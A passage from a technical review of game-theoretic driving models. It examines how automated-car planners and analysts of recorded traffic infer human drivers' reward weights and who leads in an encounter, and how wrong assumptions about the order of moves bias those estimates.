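where $b_t$ is the set of probabilities at time $t$, $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain they are, and $r_A$ is the car's ordinary reward. Sadigh chose $\lambda$, the value of information, by experiment. The car therefore looks for actions to which attentive and distracted drivers would respond differently. In one scenario it nudges into the human's lane, in another it brakes in front of the human, and in a third it inches into a junction.

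Eight people aged 21 to 26 tested this planner, either paying attention to the road or playing a game on a phone while driving. On average, the car assigned a probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when people were attentive and 0.34 when they were distracted. Its estimates for both groups were better when it probed drivers than when it only watched them. The car also adapted to its estimates, stopping at the junction for distracted drivers and even backing up to make room for them. In some cases, however, the car's ordinary reward was not enough to keep it safe, and it came dangerously close to the human's car or even collided with it.

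Sadigh created the distracted driver's reward function by taking the attentive driver's function and lowering the weight on avoiding collisions by hand, rather than learning it from distracted people. People playing a game on their phone want to avoid crashing as much as they did before, but they haven't seen the other car. They therefore don't know its trajectory, and the known-trajectory assumption is false for them. The planner represents this lack of knowledge as a weaker desire to avoid collisions.

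Treating a distracted driver as one who puts a low weight on collisions may be harmless when the car is deciding whether to pull out in the next two seconds, because both kinds of driver fail to brake. It would matter if the car sounded its horn, because a distracted driver would look up and brake hard, while one who really had a low weight on collisions would carry on. A planner that had modeled the distraction as a preference would predict that the horn has no effect.

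The same method can estimate what a driver intends. The car slows and moves over slightly to find out whether a human driver wants to merge into its lane. A driver who wants to merge then starts to do so, which reveals the driver's intention and lets the driver merge sooner, even though the car's reward function doesn't reward helping.

### A driver who doesn't make way in advance

Fisac and colleagues object that this kind of planner treats the human as a pure follower, who accommodates the car's plan and never tries to change it. They tested the consequences on a simulated two-lane motorway. The automated car's reward function favoured going slightly faster than the human and being ahead.

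Fisac and colleagues' planner has two levels. One models the next five seconds as a game with simplified car movements, and estimates how good each position is for the car in the long run. The other plans the next half second in detail and steers towards good positions. They compared this with the half-second planner alone. In an easy merge, both planners got in front of the human, but the two-level planner did so sooner. When the car started behind the human in the other lane, the half-second planner overtook but never merged. When the car started behind the human in the same lane, the half-second planner sped up, braked and stayed behind. The two-level planner completed all three manoeuvres.

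That comparison is more about how far ahead a car looks than about who leads, because Fisac and colleagues left out of both half-second planners how the car's plan influences the human. The car and the simulated human took turns adjusting their plans to each other until neither gained by changing. This is a local simultaneous-move equilibrium, with the leader's extra term set to zero as in the hand-solved merge.

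With the term restored, the two-level car in the harder merge moved across before it had fully passed the human, and the cars collided. The term also made overtaking from behind more aggressive in one version of the planner, but it changed nothing in other situations. The hand-solved merge is consistent with this, since M contributes less to the gap when it leads.

The planner predicted that the human would make way in advance, and Fisac and colleagues blame the collision on the human's failure to do so. But their simulated human correctly predicted the car's trajectory for the next half second, the detailed planner's full horizon, so ignorance of the car's plan can't be the whole explanation. The planner also modeled the human as sharing its ability to judge long-run positions, whereas the simulated human was a simple short-range planner, and this mismatch may have contributed. The car that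 crashed also combined the influence term with the five-second game, a hybrid that Sadigh and colleagues never proposed.

Another test fits the objection better. Fisac and colleagues took a planner without the five-second game and gave it a longer horizon of two seconds and several different starting guesses. They placed it behind a human who held a steady 24 m/s. At every step, the planner predicted that the human would accelerate as hard as possible to make room. The human never did, so the car had to brake abruptly. But the planner also failed to overtake a simulated human who did know its plan, so the wrong assumption about the human explains the sudden braking better than it explains the failure to pass.

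In the five-second game, the human is still a follower who responds to the car's current action in each half-second step. But because it is a feedback game, the human can exert some leadership from one step to the next. The game also allows for noisy human choices. The car overtakes when the rationality coefficient $\beta$ is 1 but stays behind when $\beta$ is below 0.3, because passing such an unpredictable human is too risky.

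All the people in these tests were simulated, whereas Sadigh's drivers were real. The collision shows how a car that plans as the leader can fail with a particular kind of driver, but it doesn't show how common such drivers are.

### Learning what a car will do

People who can't see a car's plan may still learn how it usually behaves. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) study a leader that meets the same follower repeatedly and always uses the same strategy, as a car would until its next software update. The strategy can be random, such as stopping for pedestrians 60% of the time. The follower doesn't know the probabilities, so it best-responds to the frequencies it has seen so far.

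In their example, a car and a pedestrian choose at the same moment. In each cell the car's reward comes first.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Car proceeds** | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

Crossing at once always gives the pedestrian a payoff of 1. Waiting gives 2 if the car stops and 0 if it proceeds, because the pedestrian can cross without risking a fine only when the car stops. A pedestrian who knew the car's strategy would therefore wait if the car stopped more than half the time. Against such a pedestrian, the car does best by stopping slightly more than half the time, which gives it an average payoff of about 1 per encounter.

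A pedestrian who has met the car once knows only what it did that time, so if it proceeded, the pedestrian expects it to proceed again and steps out. The car's average reward in the second encounter is then about −1.5, worse than the 0 it would get by always stopping. A car that stops 75% of the time would get 0.5 with a fully informed pedestrian, but it gets −0.13 with one who has seen it once and 0.38 with one who has seen it nine times. Karabag and colleagues call the shortfall from the fully informed case the inferability gap. They prove, for several kinds of game, that it shrinks at least as fast as the inverse square root of the number of encounters. If the car always does the same thing, the gap disappears after one encounter.

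People also drove alongside an automated car in a simulator. Less random strategies did better with these drivers, even though they would have done worse against someone who knew the car's strategy from the start. This is consistent with people having to learn a car's strategy from experience, although they may also dislike erratic cars for other reasons.

A person's inexperience can cause errors in reward inference, as T's wrong forecast did in the hand-solved merge. An analyst who assumes that the pedestrian knew the car's true stopping rate will wrongly infer from a step into the road that the pedestrian had an unusually strong wish to cross at once. As the pedestrian gains experience, their preference will appear to change, although only their forecast has changed. A planner built on the known-trajectory assumption could make this mistake with everyone who meets a new model of car for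 the first time.

### Wrong reward, wrong response

An automated car can therefore mispredict a human driver's actions because it uses the wrong reward function for the driver, or because it uses the right one but incorrectly models how the driver takes the car into account. The two errors can push the car's driving in opposite directions.

Suppose the planner used a simultaneous-move model to learn a human's gap weight from merges in which that human led. The true weight is 1, but the estimate is 0.5, for the reason worked out in the hand-solved merge. The automated car, with a weight of 1, now leads in a new merge with this human. A follower with weight $\theta$ closes a fraction $\theta/(1+\theta)$ of the gap the car leaves, so the planner predicts that the human will close a third of it, whereas a follower with a weight of 1 would close half. The car therefore closes more of the gap itself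 than it would with the correct estimate.

Treating the human as a follower has the opposite effect if they aren't following at all. With the right weight, the car contributes 2 metres and expects the human to contribute 4. It would have contributed 5 if it had assumed that the human would contribute nothing regardless of what the car did. If the human also tries to lead, each contributes 2 metres and leaves the rest to the other.

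| Weight the car assumes | What the human does | Car's contribution (m) | Human's contribution (m) | Shortfall (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | Follows | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | Follows | 3.08 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| 1 (true) | Leads | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | Leads | 3.08 | 2 | 4.92 |

The car assumes in every row that the human follows. The wrong weight makes it more cautious and the wrong response model makes it bolder, so the two errors partly cancel when both are present. Correcting only the weight would move the car from the last row to the one above it and shorten the gap by more than a metre.

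The errors can also reinforce each other. When a driver fails to foresee the other car's acceleration, the known-trajectory assumption overstates that driver's caution, by two thirds in the earlier example. A planner using the resulting weight of 1.67 would predict that a follower closes 62.5% of the gap, and would contribute only 1.23 metres itself. The assumption inflates the weight during learning and overstates the follower's response during planning, and both errors make the car bolder.

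Better reward inference alone may not be enough to make a car safer if it plans as if the human driver follows. Tests of the car should also distinguish errors in the inferred reward from errors in the assumption that the human follows. If the gap between the cars is larger than planned, the human may care more about keeping their distance than the planner estimated, or may have been reacting to something else, and the size of the gap doesn't show which explanation is right.

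### When both cars lead

Programmed cars let researchers study mistaken roles without uncertainty about rewards. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* tests two cars that approach a junction on straight, crossing paths. Each controller plans 1.5 seconds ahead and weighs speed, effort and closeness to the other car. The tests ran first in simulation, then on one-tenth-scale cars.

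When two identical cars started level under the simultaneous-move controller, both gave way and neither moved again. A difference in starting speed or position settled which car went first. Making one car the leader and the other the follower also settled it, though the leader still gave way when the predicted danger was high enough.

The small cars crashed when both were set to lead. The paper reports that the simulation had resolved the same conflict safely, with one car yielding, and attributes the difference to errors in the real cars' estimates of position and speed. But its results table gives a smallest distance of 2.3 centimetres between the centres of the simulated cars, far less than the width of a car that size. The simulated cars must have overlapped or nearly overlapped, so the roles alone may explain the crash. When both cars were set to follow, they stopped and stayed stopped,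 which is safe but blocks the junction.

The controllers also differed when the other car did not act according to the game. If it approached fast and then braked, the leader controller took the opening, while the simultaneous-move and follower controllers stayed where they were. If it kept a constant speed, the car under test gave way even with the leader controller.

The master's thesis *Nash, Stackelberg and hybrid games* compares the safety, travel efficiency and computing time of the two kinds of controller at simulated junctions. According to the hardware paper, earlier simulations of this type suggested that a simultaneous-move game among all the cars at a junction handles rule-breaking better than a set of two-car games but takes longer to compute.

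These controllers show the effects mismatched roles can have when everything else about the other car is known. None of them had to infer a reward function or deal with a person. A human driver who expects to be let in creates the same conflict as a second car set to lead, except that the human can see the danger and change their mind.

### A wrong belief that lowers the leader's cost

In the table of merges, a wrong weight helped the car because it offset a wrong response model. *When the Correct Model Fails* proves that a wrong belief about the follower can help even when the follower does follow.

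This is impossible in a single merge like the one solved by hand. If the human follows, a leader with the true weight already chooses the contribution with the lowest cost, 20, and the wrong weight of 0.5 raises that cost to 21.4. This changes when the leader plans several steps and then replans partway through, as most automated cars do.

In one five-step example, both players try to bring a quantity from 7.6 to zero with little effort. The leader replans after three steps. In one case it knows the follower's true cost function, and in the other it assumes a penalty on the follower's effort that is less than half the true one.

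| | Leader knows the truth | Leader has the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's first action | −4.6 | −2.28 |
| Follower's first action | −7.53 | −13.43 |
| Leader's cost before replanning | 1,443 | 1,228 |
| Leader's cost after replanning | 51 | 163 |
| Leader's total cost | 1,494 | 1,391 |

The mistaken leader does less because it expects the follower to do more. The real follower sees how much remains undone and does more, so the leader's total cost falls by 7%. The well-informed leader misses this reduction because its first plan was the best one for all five steps only if it kept to that plan. It then replanned, and so carried out a mixture of two plans that it had never optimised as a whole.

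The result also holds for some feedback games. The leader may want to commit to doing little later, but at the later step it will do whatever is best at that point. A false belief that the follower will do nearly everything has much the same effect as that commitment. In an eight-step example, this belief cut the leader's cost from 347 to 299.

These cases are exceptions. Each comparison used 1,000 simulated encounters in which the leader tried to stay on its path while avoiding a follower that might track, ignore or avoid it. A false belief sometimes gave the lowest cost when the follower tracked or avoided the leader. But on average across the encounters, the true belief came closest to the lowest cost, and false beliefs usually led to much higher costs. A leader that updated its belief from what it saw did nearly as well as possible on average.

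Sadigh's planner also replans at every step, so the same effect could occur there. If engineers tuned a human's inferred gap weight to make the car's journeys as smooth as possible, they might choose a weight that improves the car's driving but doesn't describe the human accurately. To check the weight, they would need to compare the planner's predictions with what people do, including in encounters where no automated car is acting to influence them.

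## Fitting interaction models to recorded traffic

Researchers can check inferred weights against the true reward functions of simulated drivers, but nobody knows the true reward functions of drivers in a traffic recording. Researchers can only test a model indirectly, by measuring how closely it fits the movements used to tune it, how well it predicts other drivers, and whether a driver's estimated weights stay the same from one moment to the next. A wrong interaction model can still closely fit the movements used to tune it. In the hand-solved merge, three models with different weights fitted one recording exactly.

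### One cost model, three kinds of driver

Khakpour and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of the interaction model by keeping the cost function and fitting procedure the same and changing only how drivers take each other into account. They fitted simultaneous-move, independent and cooperative versions. In the cooperative version, all the drivers minimise the sum of everyone's costs, so a driver accepts a delay if it reduces the others' costs by more than it raises the driver's own.

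The recordings show evening rush-hour traffic at four intersections in Washington, D.C., three of which have traffic lights. Khakpour and colleagues cut them into encounters of about eight seconds, each with a central vehicle and up to five others. They estimated ten parameters for each of 819 vehicles, using an inverse-game solver that fits one vehicle at a time. The solver goes through the vehicles twice because the best values for one driver depend on the values for the others.

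After fitting, the simultaneous-move version had an average position error of 1.00 metre, compared with 1.03 and 1.05 metres for the other two versions. Such small differences are to be expected, because ten parameters for eight seconds of driving give ample flexibility to compensate for a wrong interaction model. The fitting procedure also supplied every version with each car's final position and the time it got there.

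Predicting new drivers is harder because a simulator's parameters can't be fitted to their behavior in advance. Khakpour and colleagues gave each new vehicle the average parameters of drivers who had made the same movement (left, right or straight on) at the same type of intersection. They tested this method on 96 vehicles they had set aside. They then cross-validated it on the original 819, repeatedly estimating the averages from nine tenths of the encounters and predicting the rest.

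| Average position error (m) | Simultaneous | Independent | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 new vehicles, end point known | 4.33 | 4.41 | 4.09 |
| 96 new vehicles, only route known | 7.42 | 7.79 | 7.91 |
| Cross-validation, only route known | 7.45 | 7.78 | 7.77 |
| of these, another vehicle within 20 m | 7.62 | 8.09 | 8.04 |
| of these, no vehicle within 20 m | 7.16 | 7.23 | 7.31 |

When the models were given each car's end point, none of the differences were statistically significant. When they were given only the route, the simultaneous-move version did best. In the cross-validation, its advantage over the independent version was 0.47 metres for drivers with another vehicle nearby and only 0.07 metres for the rest. This pattern would be expected if the advantage came from modelling the interaction. Khakpour and colleagues conclude that these drivers are best described as anticipating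 each other while pursuing their own goals.

The result supports that conclusion less firmly than it seems, because the independent version uses a crude forecast in which every other car heads for its destination at its preferred speed and ignores all traffic. A driver who foresaw that the car ahead would slow down for a turning vehicle, but didn't expect anyone to react to their own car, would fit neither version. Some of the 0.47 metres may therefore reflect better forecasts of other cars rather than mutual anticipation.

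The advantage is also small compared with the remaining error, at 4% over all the vehicles and 6% over those with another vehicle nearby. About 90% of the squared error on the new vehicles lies along the car's path, so the models mostly get the timing wrong, partly because the recordings don't include traffic signal changes. The way of assigning parameters matters about as much as the interaction model. When Khakpour and colleagues gave each new vehicle all ten parameters of one randomly chosen driver from its group instead of the group's average, the error fell by 0.39 metres, though with so few vehicles this could be chance.

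For comparison, a standard reward-inference method for single drivers had a cross-validated error of 8.38 metres. It used one reward function for everyone and assumed other cars keep a constant speed, so its larger error has several possible causes.

Khakpour and colleagues estimated the parameters separately for each version but don't report how the weights differed. Their comparison shows that versions with nearly equal fits can differ in how accurately they predict, but it doesn't show how much the interaction model changes the inferred preferences.

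### A weight that the recordings don't reveal

One of the ten parameters, the conflict weight, measures how much a driver wants to avoid coming close to crossing traffic. To see whether the recordings determine it, Khakpour and colleagues set it to nine values between 10 and 1,000, kept the other parameters fixed and solved the encounters again. The recordings didn't determine the weight for 71% of the 55 drivers who faced crossing traffic, because the fit didn't get noticeably worse on at least one side of the estimated value.

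The shape of the cost explains why. The model predicts how far apart the two cars will be half a second, one second and one and a half seconds ahead. At each of these times, it charges the driver an amount proportional to

$$w_c\, e^{-d^2/18}$$

where $w_c$ is the conflict weight and $d$ the predicted distance in metres. At 3 metres, the exponential is 0.61. At 9 metres it is 0.011, and at 13 metres it is below 0.0001. In the recordings, the median predicted distance was between 9 and 13 metres, so the charge was close to zero for most drivers, whatever their weight.

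Drivers may have stayed that far apart because they dislike conflicts, because a traffic light separated them, or because they happened to arrive at different times. Fitting the model doesn't show which reason applies, because the model takes each car's end point and arrival time as inputs and can reproduce most of the trajectory without the conflict term.

The conflict weight matters a great deal when cars come close. Khakpour and colleagues took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles and shifted one car in each pair so that both would reach the crossing point within two seconds of each other. Of the 93 resulting simulated encounters, 48% ended in a collision with a weight of 10, 43% with 100 and 12% with 1,000.

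They therefore recommend setting this weight to meet a safety target instead of estimating it. Setting it to 1,000 and raising the weight on smooth steering also reduced the cross-validated error from 7.45 to 7.29 metres. So the weights that the researchers chose for safety and comfort predicted human driving slightly better than the ones they had inferred from it. Better prediction supports a model as a whole, but it doesn't show that each weight describes what drivers want.

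The same problem affects comparisons between groups of drivers. Among drivers going straight on, the median conflict weight was 199 at the intersection without lights and 68 at those with lights. Khakpour and colleagues present this difference as descriptive because the groups are small. Since most of the individual weights are unidentified, it may also be weak evidence of how much the drivers cared about conflict.

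Recordings with so few close encounters are also a poor test of the order of moves. If the conflict cost is near zero, a change in one car's path hardly changes the other driver's best response. The leader's extra term, $dy/dx$ in the hand-solved merge, is therefore near zero, and every order of moves predicts nearly the same driving.

Khakpour and colleagues checked their solutions by holding the other cars' movements fixed and searching for a plan that would lower one driver's cost. For 93 to 94% of drivers in the converged solutions, no plan lowered the cost by more than 1%. Their solver assumes feedback play, in which a driver can gain by provoking a reaction. If such gains had been large, the drivers' plans would often have been poor responses to cars that could not react. Although about 40% of the drivers had no other vehicle nearby, the result also suggests that influencing others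 mattered little here.

Khakpour and colleagues did not fit a leader-follower version. It might have done about as well as the simultaneous-move version on these recordings, but that would not have shown that the order of moves is unimportant at a crowded merge. Gaps between cars in the same lane are more informative. The recordings identified the gap weight for 79% of the 28 drivers tested who were following another car.

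### How much a single choice says about safety

Khakpour and colleagues fitted whole trajectories. In *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023) instead asked which weights on safety and progress would make a driver's choice, such as waiting or turning, the best available. They used drone recordings of 1,667 encounters at a signalised intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a pedestrian crossing.

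They repeated the estimation for the simultaneous-move model and for two models in which drivers ignore what the other road user will probably do. An optimist picks the action with the best possible outcome, and a pessimist picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

An example game from the paper shows how the reasoning model affects the estimate. A driver waiting to turn right sees an approaching car, which may speed up or slow down. Each outcome has a safety score and a progress score.

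| | Other car speeds up | Other car slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | safety 0.5, progress 0.1 | safety 0.8, progress 0.1 |
| **Turn** | safety −0.9, progress 1 | safety 0.2, progress −0.5 |

Suppose the other car speeds up and the driver waits. Let $w$ be the driver's weight on safety and $1-w$ the weight on progress. In the simultaneous-move model, waiting must be at least as good as turning in front of a car that is speeding up:

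$$0.5w + 0.1(1-w) \;\ge\; -0.9w + (1-w)$$

This holds if $w$ is at least 0.39. An optimist compares the best outcomes of waiting and turning, and waits only if $w$ is at least 0.35. A pessimist waits whatever the value of $w$, because the worst outcome of turning is always worse than the worst outcome of waiting. One observation therefore rules out more than a third of the possible safety weights under two of the models and none under the third.

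As in the go-or-yield game, the simultaneous-move condition would also hold if the driver followed, but not if the driver led.

Sarkar and colleagues found weights that explained every choice in all three settings under all three reasoning models, so fit doesn't distinguish between the models. The 100% success rate is also a little suspicious, because the pessimist in the example would never turn, at any weight. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that their approximate method for optimists and pessimists may have made solutions easier to find.

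They also tried a different kind of preference, as a test that the models could fail. Under this preference, a driver considers only safety until an action is safe enough, and then considers only progress.

| Choices explained by a safety threshold | Simultaneous | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 68% | 72.2% | 72.3% |
| Roundabout | 96.9% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 100% | 66.9% | 64.3% |

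The simultaneous-move model explains far more of the choices at roundabouts and crossings but slightly fewer at the intersection. The assumed form of the reward function therefore determines whether one reasoning model fits the data better than another.

The distributions of the estimates changed little with the reasoning model. Under all three models, most safety weights clustered near the two ends of the scale, and the safety thresholds were centred near zero. Sarkar and colleagues plot these distributions but don't report how much each driver's estimate changes between models, which could be a lot for some drivers even when the distributions are similar.

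They interpret the clusters as a sign that drivers tend to care mainly about safety or mainly about progress. But the estimation method could produce clusters by itself. For the simultaneous-move model, of all the weights that fit, it picks the one that gives the chosen action the highest total score. With only two weights, that is almost always one end of the permitted range. In the example, any safety weight from 0.39 to 1 explains the waiting, and the method returns 1. A driver with a weight of 0.5 would therefore look like someone who cares only about safety.

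### The same encounters with and without a leader

Sarkar and colleagues used a leader-follower model for prediction. They trained a statistical model that used drivers' speed, their manoeuvre, the setting and the reasoning model to predict the weights drivers put on safety and progress. They then solved new encounters with several games, including a simultaneous-move game and, for encounters between only two road users, a leader-follower game. The follower was the driver about to enter, because that driver didn't have right of way. The learned weights predicted manoeuvres better than equal weights in every game.

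This is encouraging for prediction, but it is weak evidence about which game is right, because learned weights can also improve a wrong model's predictions by compensating for some of its errors. Sarkar and colleagues also did not estimate weights under the leader-follower model, so their results can't show how the inferred preferences would change if one driver were assumed to lead.

A search found no studies that inferred weights from the same recorded merges under both a simultaneous-move and a leader-follower model. Lin and Tian list models of both kinds for on-ramp merging, but from separate studies. Li and colleagues report in *Choose Your Game Wisely* that researchers have compared the two kinds of game within one decision framework to see how the structure affects what drivers do. It is therefore still unknown how much the choice of model changes the weights inferred for real drivers.

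### When noise makes up for a wrong model

An earlier comparison by Sarkar and Czarnecki, *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, let the level of noise vary but gave every driver the same fixed weights: 0.25 on distance from other vehicles, 0.5 on respecting pedestrians' right of way and 0.25 on progress. Sarkar and Czarnecki filmed 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians from a drone at a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, and set up 12,526 games around cars turning left or right.

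Sarkar and Czarnecki compared 25 models of behaviour from three families, none of which includes a leader. In the first family, drivers are noisy optimists or pessimists. The second mixes such drivers with others who best-respond to them. In the third, drivers aim for a simultaneous-move equilibrium but sometimes make mistakes, and mistakes that lose more reward are rarer.

The equilibrium models generally did best. The best fit came from versions in which drivers consider one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre another car might make, plus the most extreme trajectories possible. But if drivers consider only the typical trajectories, the equilibrium model predicts new data worse than any of the other 24 models. So an assumption about which trajectories drivers consider can matter more than the choice between equilibrium and simpler reasoning. A traffic analyst could easily make that assumption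 without noticing, by choosing a small set of trajectories to shorten the computation.

The estimated noise also varied more between situations than between models. For example, drivers followed the models' predictions much more closely when they were turning right or when the light was red or amber. Sarkar and Czarnecki conclude that no single model suits every situation.

With fixed weights, the noise term has to account for every error in the model. A driver who cares more about progress than the assumed weight of 0.25 implies will often turn when the model predicts waiting, and the analyst will record this as error. Sarkar and colleagues point out in the later study that if a model allows for enough imperfect reasoning, its failures can be attributed to that reasoning however wrong its weights are.

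### Selfish drivers who look competitive

Some researchers estimate how much drivers care about each other. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrow a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It is an angle $\varphi$ that sets how a driver weighs their own reward against the other driver's:

$$U = \cos\varphi \cdot R_{\text{own}} + \sin\varphi \cdot R_{\text{other}}$$

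At 0° the driver is selfish. At 45° the driver cares equally about both drivers' rewards, and at −45° the driver is competitive and gains from the other's loss. A courteous through driver would have a positive angle.

Schwarting and colleagues assume simultaneous moves. They accept that a leader-follower game could describe cars arriving one after another at a four-way stop, but argue that in much other traffic it is unclear who leads. They used their model to predict the cars' movements in 92 recorded merges from an on-ramp into congestion on US Highway 101, and compared its squared errors with those of a model in which drivers treat other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

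| Model | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Other cars as obstacles | 1.00 |
| Simultaneous-move game, selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Same game, best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Same game, angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The game alone accounts for about a fifth of the total improvement, and the rest came from adding the angle and letting it change. The angle is therefore useful for prediction, but an adjustable number may improve a forecast for reasons unrelated to how much a driver cares about others.

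In one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, the through driver looks selfish after two seconds and leaves too little room. At five seconds the driver drops back and looks more considerate, then closes the gap after the merge and looks selfish again. The driver may really have become more considerate for a moment, or may have expected the other car to wait and slowed down on realising that it was merging anyway. In a simultaneous-move equilibrium, each driver's expectation of the other is correct, so the model cannot represent this surprise and can explain the braking only by changing the driver's preference. Schwarting and colleagues also point out that there is little evidence for estimating the preference before and after the interaction.

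They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, by more than chance could plausibly explain. The hand-solved merge shows that the assumed order of moves could create such a difference. Suppose both drivers are selfish, both have a gap weight of 1, and the merging driver, M, leads. As before, M speeds up by $x = 2$ metres, the through driver, T, brakes by $y = 4$ metres, and the shortfall is $s = 4$ metres.

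An analyst who knows the gap weights but assumes simultaneous moves now looks for the angle at which M's 2 metres are a best response to T's 4. Speeding up slightly more changes M's own cost at a rate of $2x - 2s$ and lowers T's cost at a rate of $2s$. These effects, weighted by the angle, must cancel:

$$\cos\varphi\,(x-s) - \sin\varphi\, s = 0, \qquad \tan\varphi = \frac{x-s}{s} = -\frac12$$

The analyst infers an angle of −27° for M, which is well toward fully competitive, and 0° for T. But M does not want to harm T and contributes little only because T will do more. If instead two selfish drivers move at once and the analyst assumes that M leads, the error is reversed and M appears to have an angle of +27°.

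One would therefore expect Schwarting and colleagues' finding if merging drivers tend to lead and nobody in the data is competitive. But the finding doesn't show that merging drivers lead. They may be more competitive, or the end of the lane may give them a reason to press forward that the reward function doesn't fully capture.

### Drivers who anticipate each other's response

Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, studied 613 encounters between a car turning left and an oncoming car at an intersection in Shanghai. They assume instead that drivers predict the other's best response to each plan they might choose and pick a plan accordingly, so both reason like leaders. They also define the angle differently, so that it weighs a driver's own progress against the shared benefit of keeping apart.

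Zhao and colleagues report angles in radians, converted here to degrees. Oncoming drivers averaged close to 0°, and left-turning drivers who yielded averaged 11°. Left-turning drivers who went first fell into two groups, one cooperative at 15° and one competitive at −19°. The competitive group started with slightly more time to spare, and the time between the two cars at the crossing point was about the same in both groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the competitive drivers were showing that they would not yield, rather than taking a serious risk.

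The formula they use to compute the drivers' plans may affect these angles. To make the problem solvable, they replace the other driver's optimisation with the conditions that its solution must satisfy, and add the other driver's utility to the planning driver's objective. The added term is meant to ensure that the solution is a maximum for the other driver, but it also makes the planning driver behave as if they cared about the other driver's utility. The estimate then has to move towards competitiveness to explain the behaviour of a driver who doesn't care about it.

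In the hand-solved merge, this kind of angle is another way to write the gap weight, and M's true weight of 1 corresponds to 45°. If M leads and speeds up by 2 metres, an analyst who knows T's weight infers the following.

| Assumption about M | Inferred angle |
|---|---|
| M leads and considers only its own costs | 45° (true) |
| M and T move at once | 27° |
| M leads, with T's utility added to M's objective | −45° |

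The last row applies the formula as Zhao and colleagues give it, and its effect in their fuller model could be much smaller. Their simulation can't show whether it is, because the simulated drivers, one competitive and one cooperative, followed the same model that was used to recover their angles. They also repeated the estimate for one recorded encounter with two other reward functions and found the same trend. This is evidence that the choice of reward terms wasn't decisive, but they didn't repeat the estimate with another interaction model.

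The review *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes that game-based estimates of social preference assume that one car can access the other drivers' cost functions. It describes an alternative, CMetric, that measures driving style without this assumption. Such a measure can help predict what an aggressive driver will do next, but it does not show whether the driver pressed forward because they were indifferent to others or because they expected others to give way.

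Recording the same drivers both when they merge and when others merge into their lane would help to separate these explanations. A driver who looks competitive in both roles is probably competitive. One who looks competitive only when merging may be leading, although the end of the lane could also be the cause. Direct measurements of who moves first could narrow this down without relying on the inferred preferences.

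## Who moves first on real roads

If analysts could tell from a recording which driver led, they could set the order of moves before estimating any reward function, which would remove one source of error from the gap weight. In *Choose Your Game Wisely* (August 2026), Li and colleagues try to infer that order from when two drivers change speed.

### Timing changes of speed

Li and colleagues used six public collections of recorded traffic. Three come from drones over German roads: highD (motorways), inD (intersections) and rounD (roundabouts). INTERACTION covers several kinds of road, while Waymo and nuPlan cover mainly city streets. From these recordings, they extracted 11,879 encounters between two cars and sorted them into following, merging and conflicting. In a conflicting encounter, the cars' paths cross or converge from different directions.

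To find encounters, they looked for pairs of cars that would soon have been in the same place at the same time if both had held their speed. They kept a pair only if at least one driver's speed then changed clearly more than it did when no other car was in the way. Merging and conflicting cars also had to reach the shared stretch of road within a second of each other.

Li and colleagues then compared each car's speed with the speed expected from the road alone, including its bends and stop lines. A speed change begins when the difference exceeds 0.3 m/s and stays above that threshold for at least 400 milliseconds. An encounter is concurrent if all the changes begin within 400 milliseconds of each other, and sequential if one driver clearly changes speed before the other. The order in a sequential encounter is stable if it reverses at most once, and alternating if it reverses more often. If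 only one driver changes speed, the encounter is one-sided.

| Dataset and type of encounter | Concurrent | Stable order | Alternating order | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD (motorways), merging | 44% | 46% | 2% | 8% |
| inD (intersections), merging | 54% | 36% | 9% | 1% |
| inD, conflicting | 46% | 43% | 8% | 3% |
| rounD (roundabouts), merging | 51% | 43% | 2% | 5% |
| rounD, conflicting | 34% | 51% | 2% | 13% |
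| INTERACTION (mixed), merging | 59% | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| INTERACTION, conflicting | 44% | 42% | 6% | 7% |
| Waymo (city streets), merging | 52% | 33% | 8% | 6% |
| Waymo, conflicting | 52% | 34% | 7% | 6% |
| nuPlan (city streets), merging | 58% | 31% | 3% | 9% |
| nuPlan, conflicting | 55% | 30% | 4% | 11% |

The figures were similar for cars following each other in one lane, where 45 to 52% of encounters were concurrent. Li and colleagues conclude that concurrent, sequential and persistently ordered encounters all occur in ordinary traffic, and that different games suit different encounters. If timing did reveal which game drivers were playing, an analyst who fitted a single model to every merge would use the wrong one about half the time.

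The differences between settings are less certain because the motorway recordings contain only 63 merges, of which 28 were concurrent and 30 sequential. The high share of stable orders is also partly due to the short encounters, which typically lasted two to three and a half seconds and left little time for the order to reverse twice.

The speed threshold can even put the drivers in the wrong order. Suppose the merging driver, M, starts to speed up at 0.2 m/s², and the through driver, T, starts to brake 0.9 seconds later at 3 m/s². M needs 1.5 seconds to cross the threshold and T needs 0.1, so T's change registers half a second before M's. This error tends to make the driver who changes speed faster look like the first mover, and at a merge that is probably the driver who brakes.

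Li and colleagues also tested whether one driver's change was a response to the other's. Averaged over the six datasets, they found a response in 41% of the pairs they could assess, and they conclude that changing first doesn't always produce a response. The figure only weakly supports that conclusion, because it leaves out pairs in which the other driver didn't respond at all and compares responses only with cases in which the other driver had already begun to change speed. Their definition also appears to count each encounter in both directions. If T responds to M, the encounter adds one response (T to M) and one case in which the other driver had already changed (M, seen from T's side). The figure could then be about 50% even if the driver who changed second always responded.

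About 64% of the responses came within 400 milliseconds. Drivers usually take longer than that to brake for something unexpected, so in many cases the responding driver was probably anticipating the other car or reacting to something both drivers had seen earlier.

### Changing speed first and leading

The interaction models treat drivers' moves as sequential or simultaneous depending on what each driver knows when choosing. Moves made seconds apart count as simultaneous if neither driver knew the other's choice, so the order in which two drivers change speed can differ from their roles in the game.

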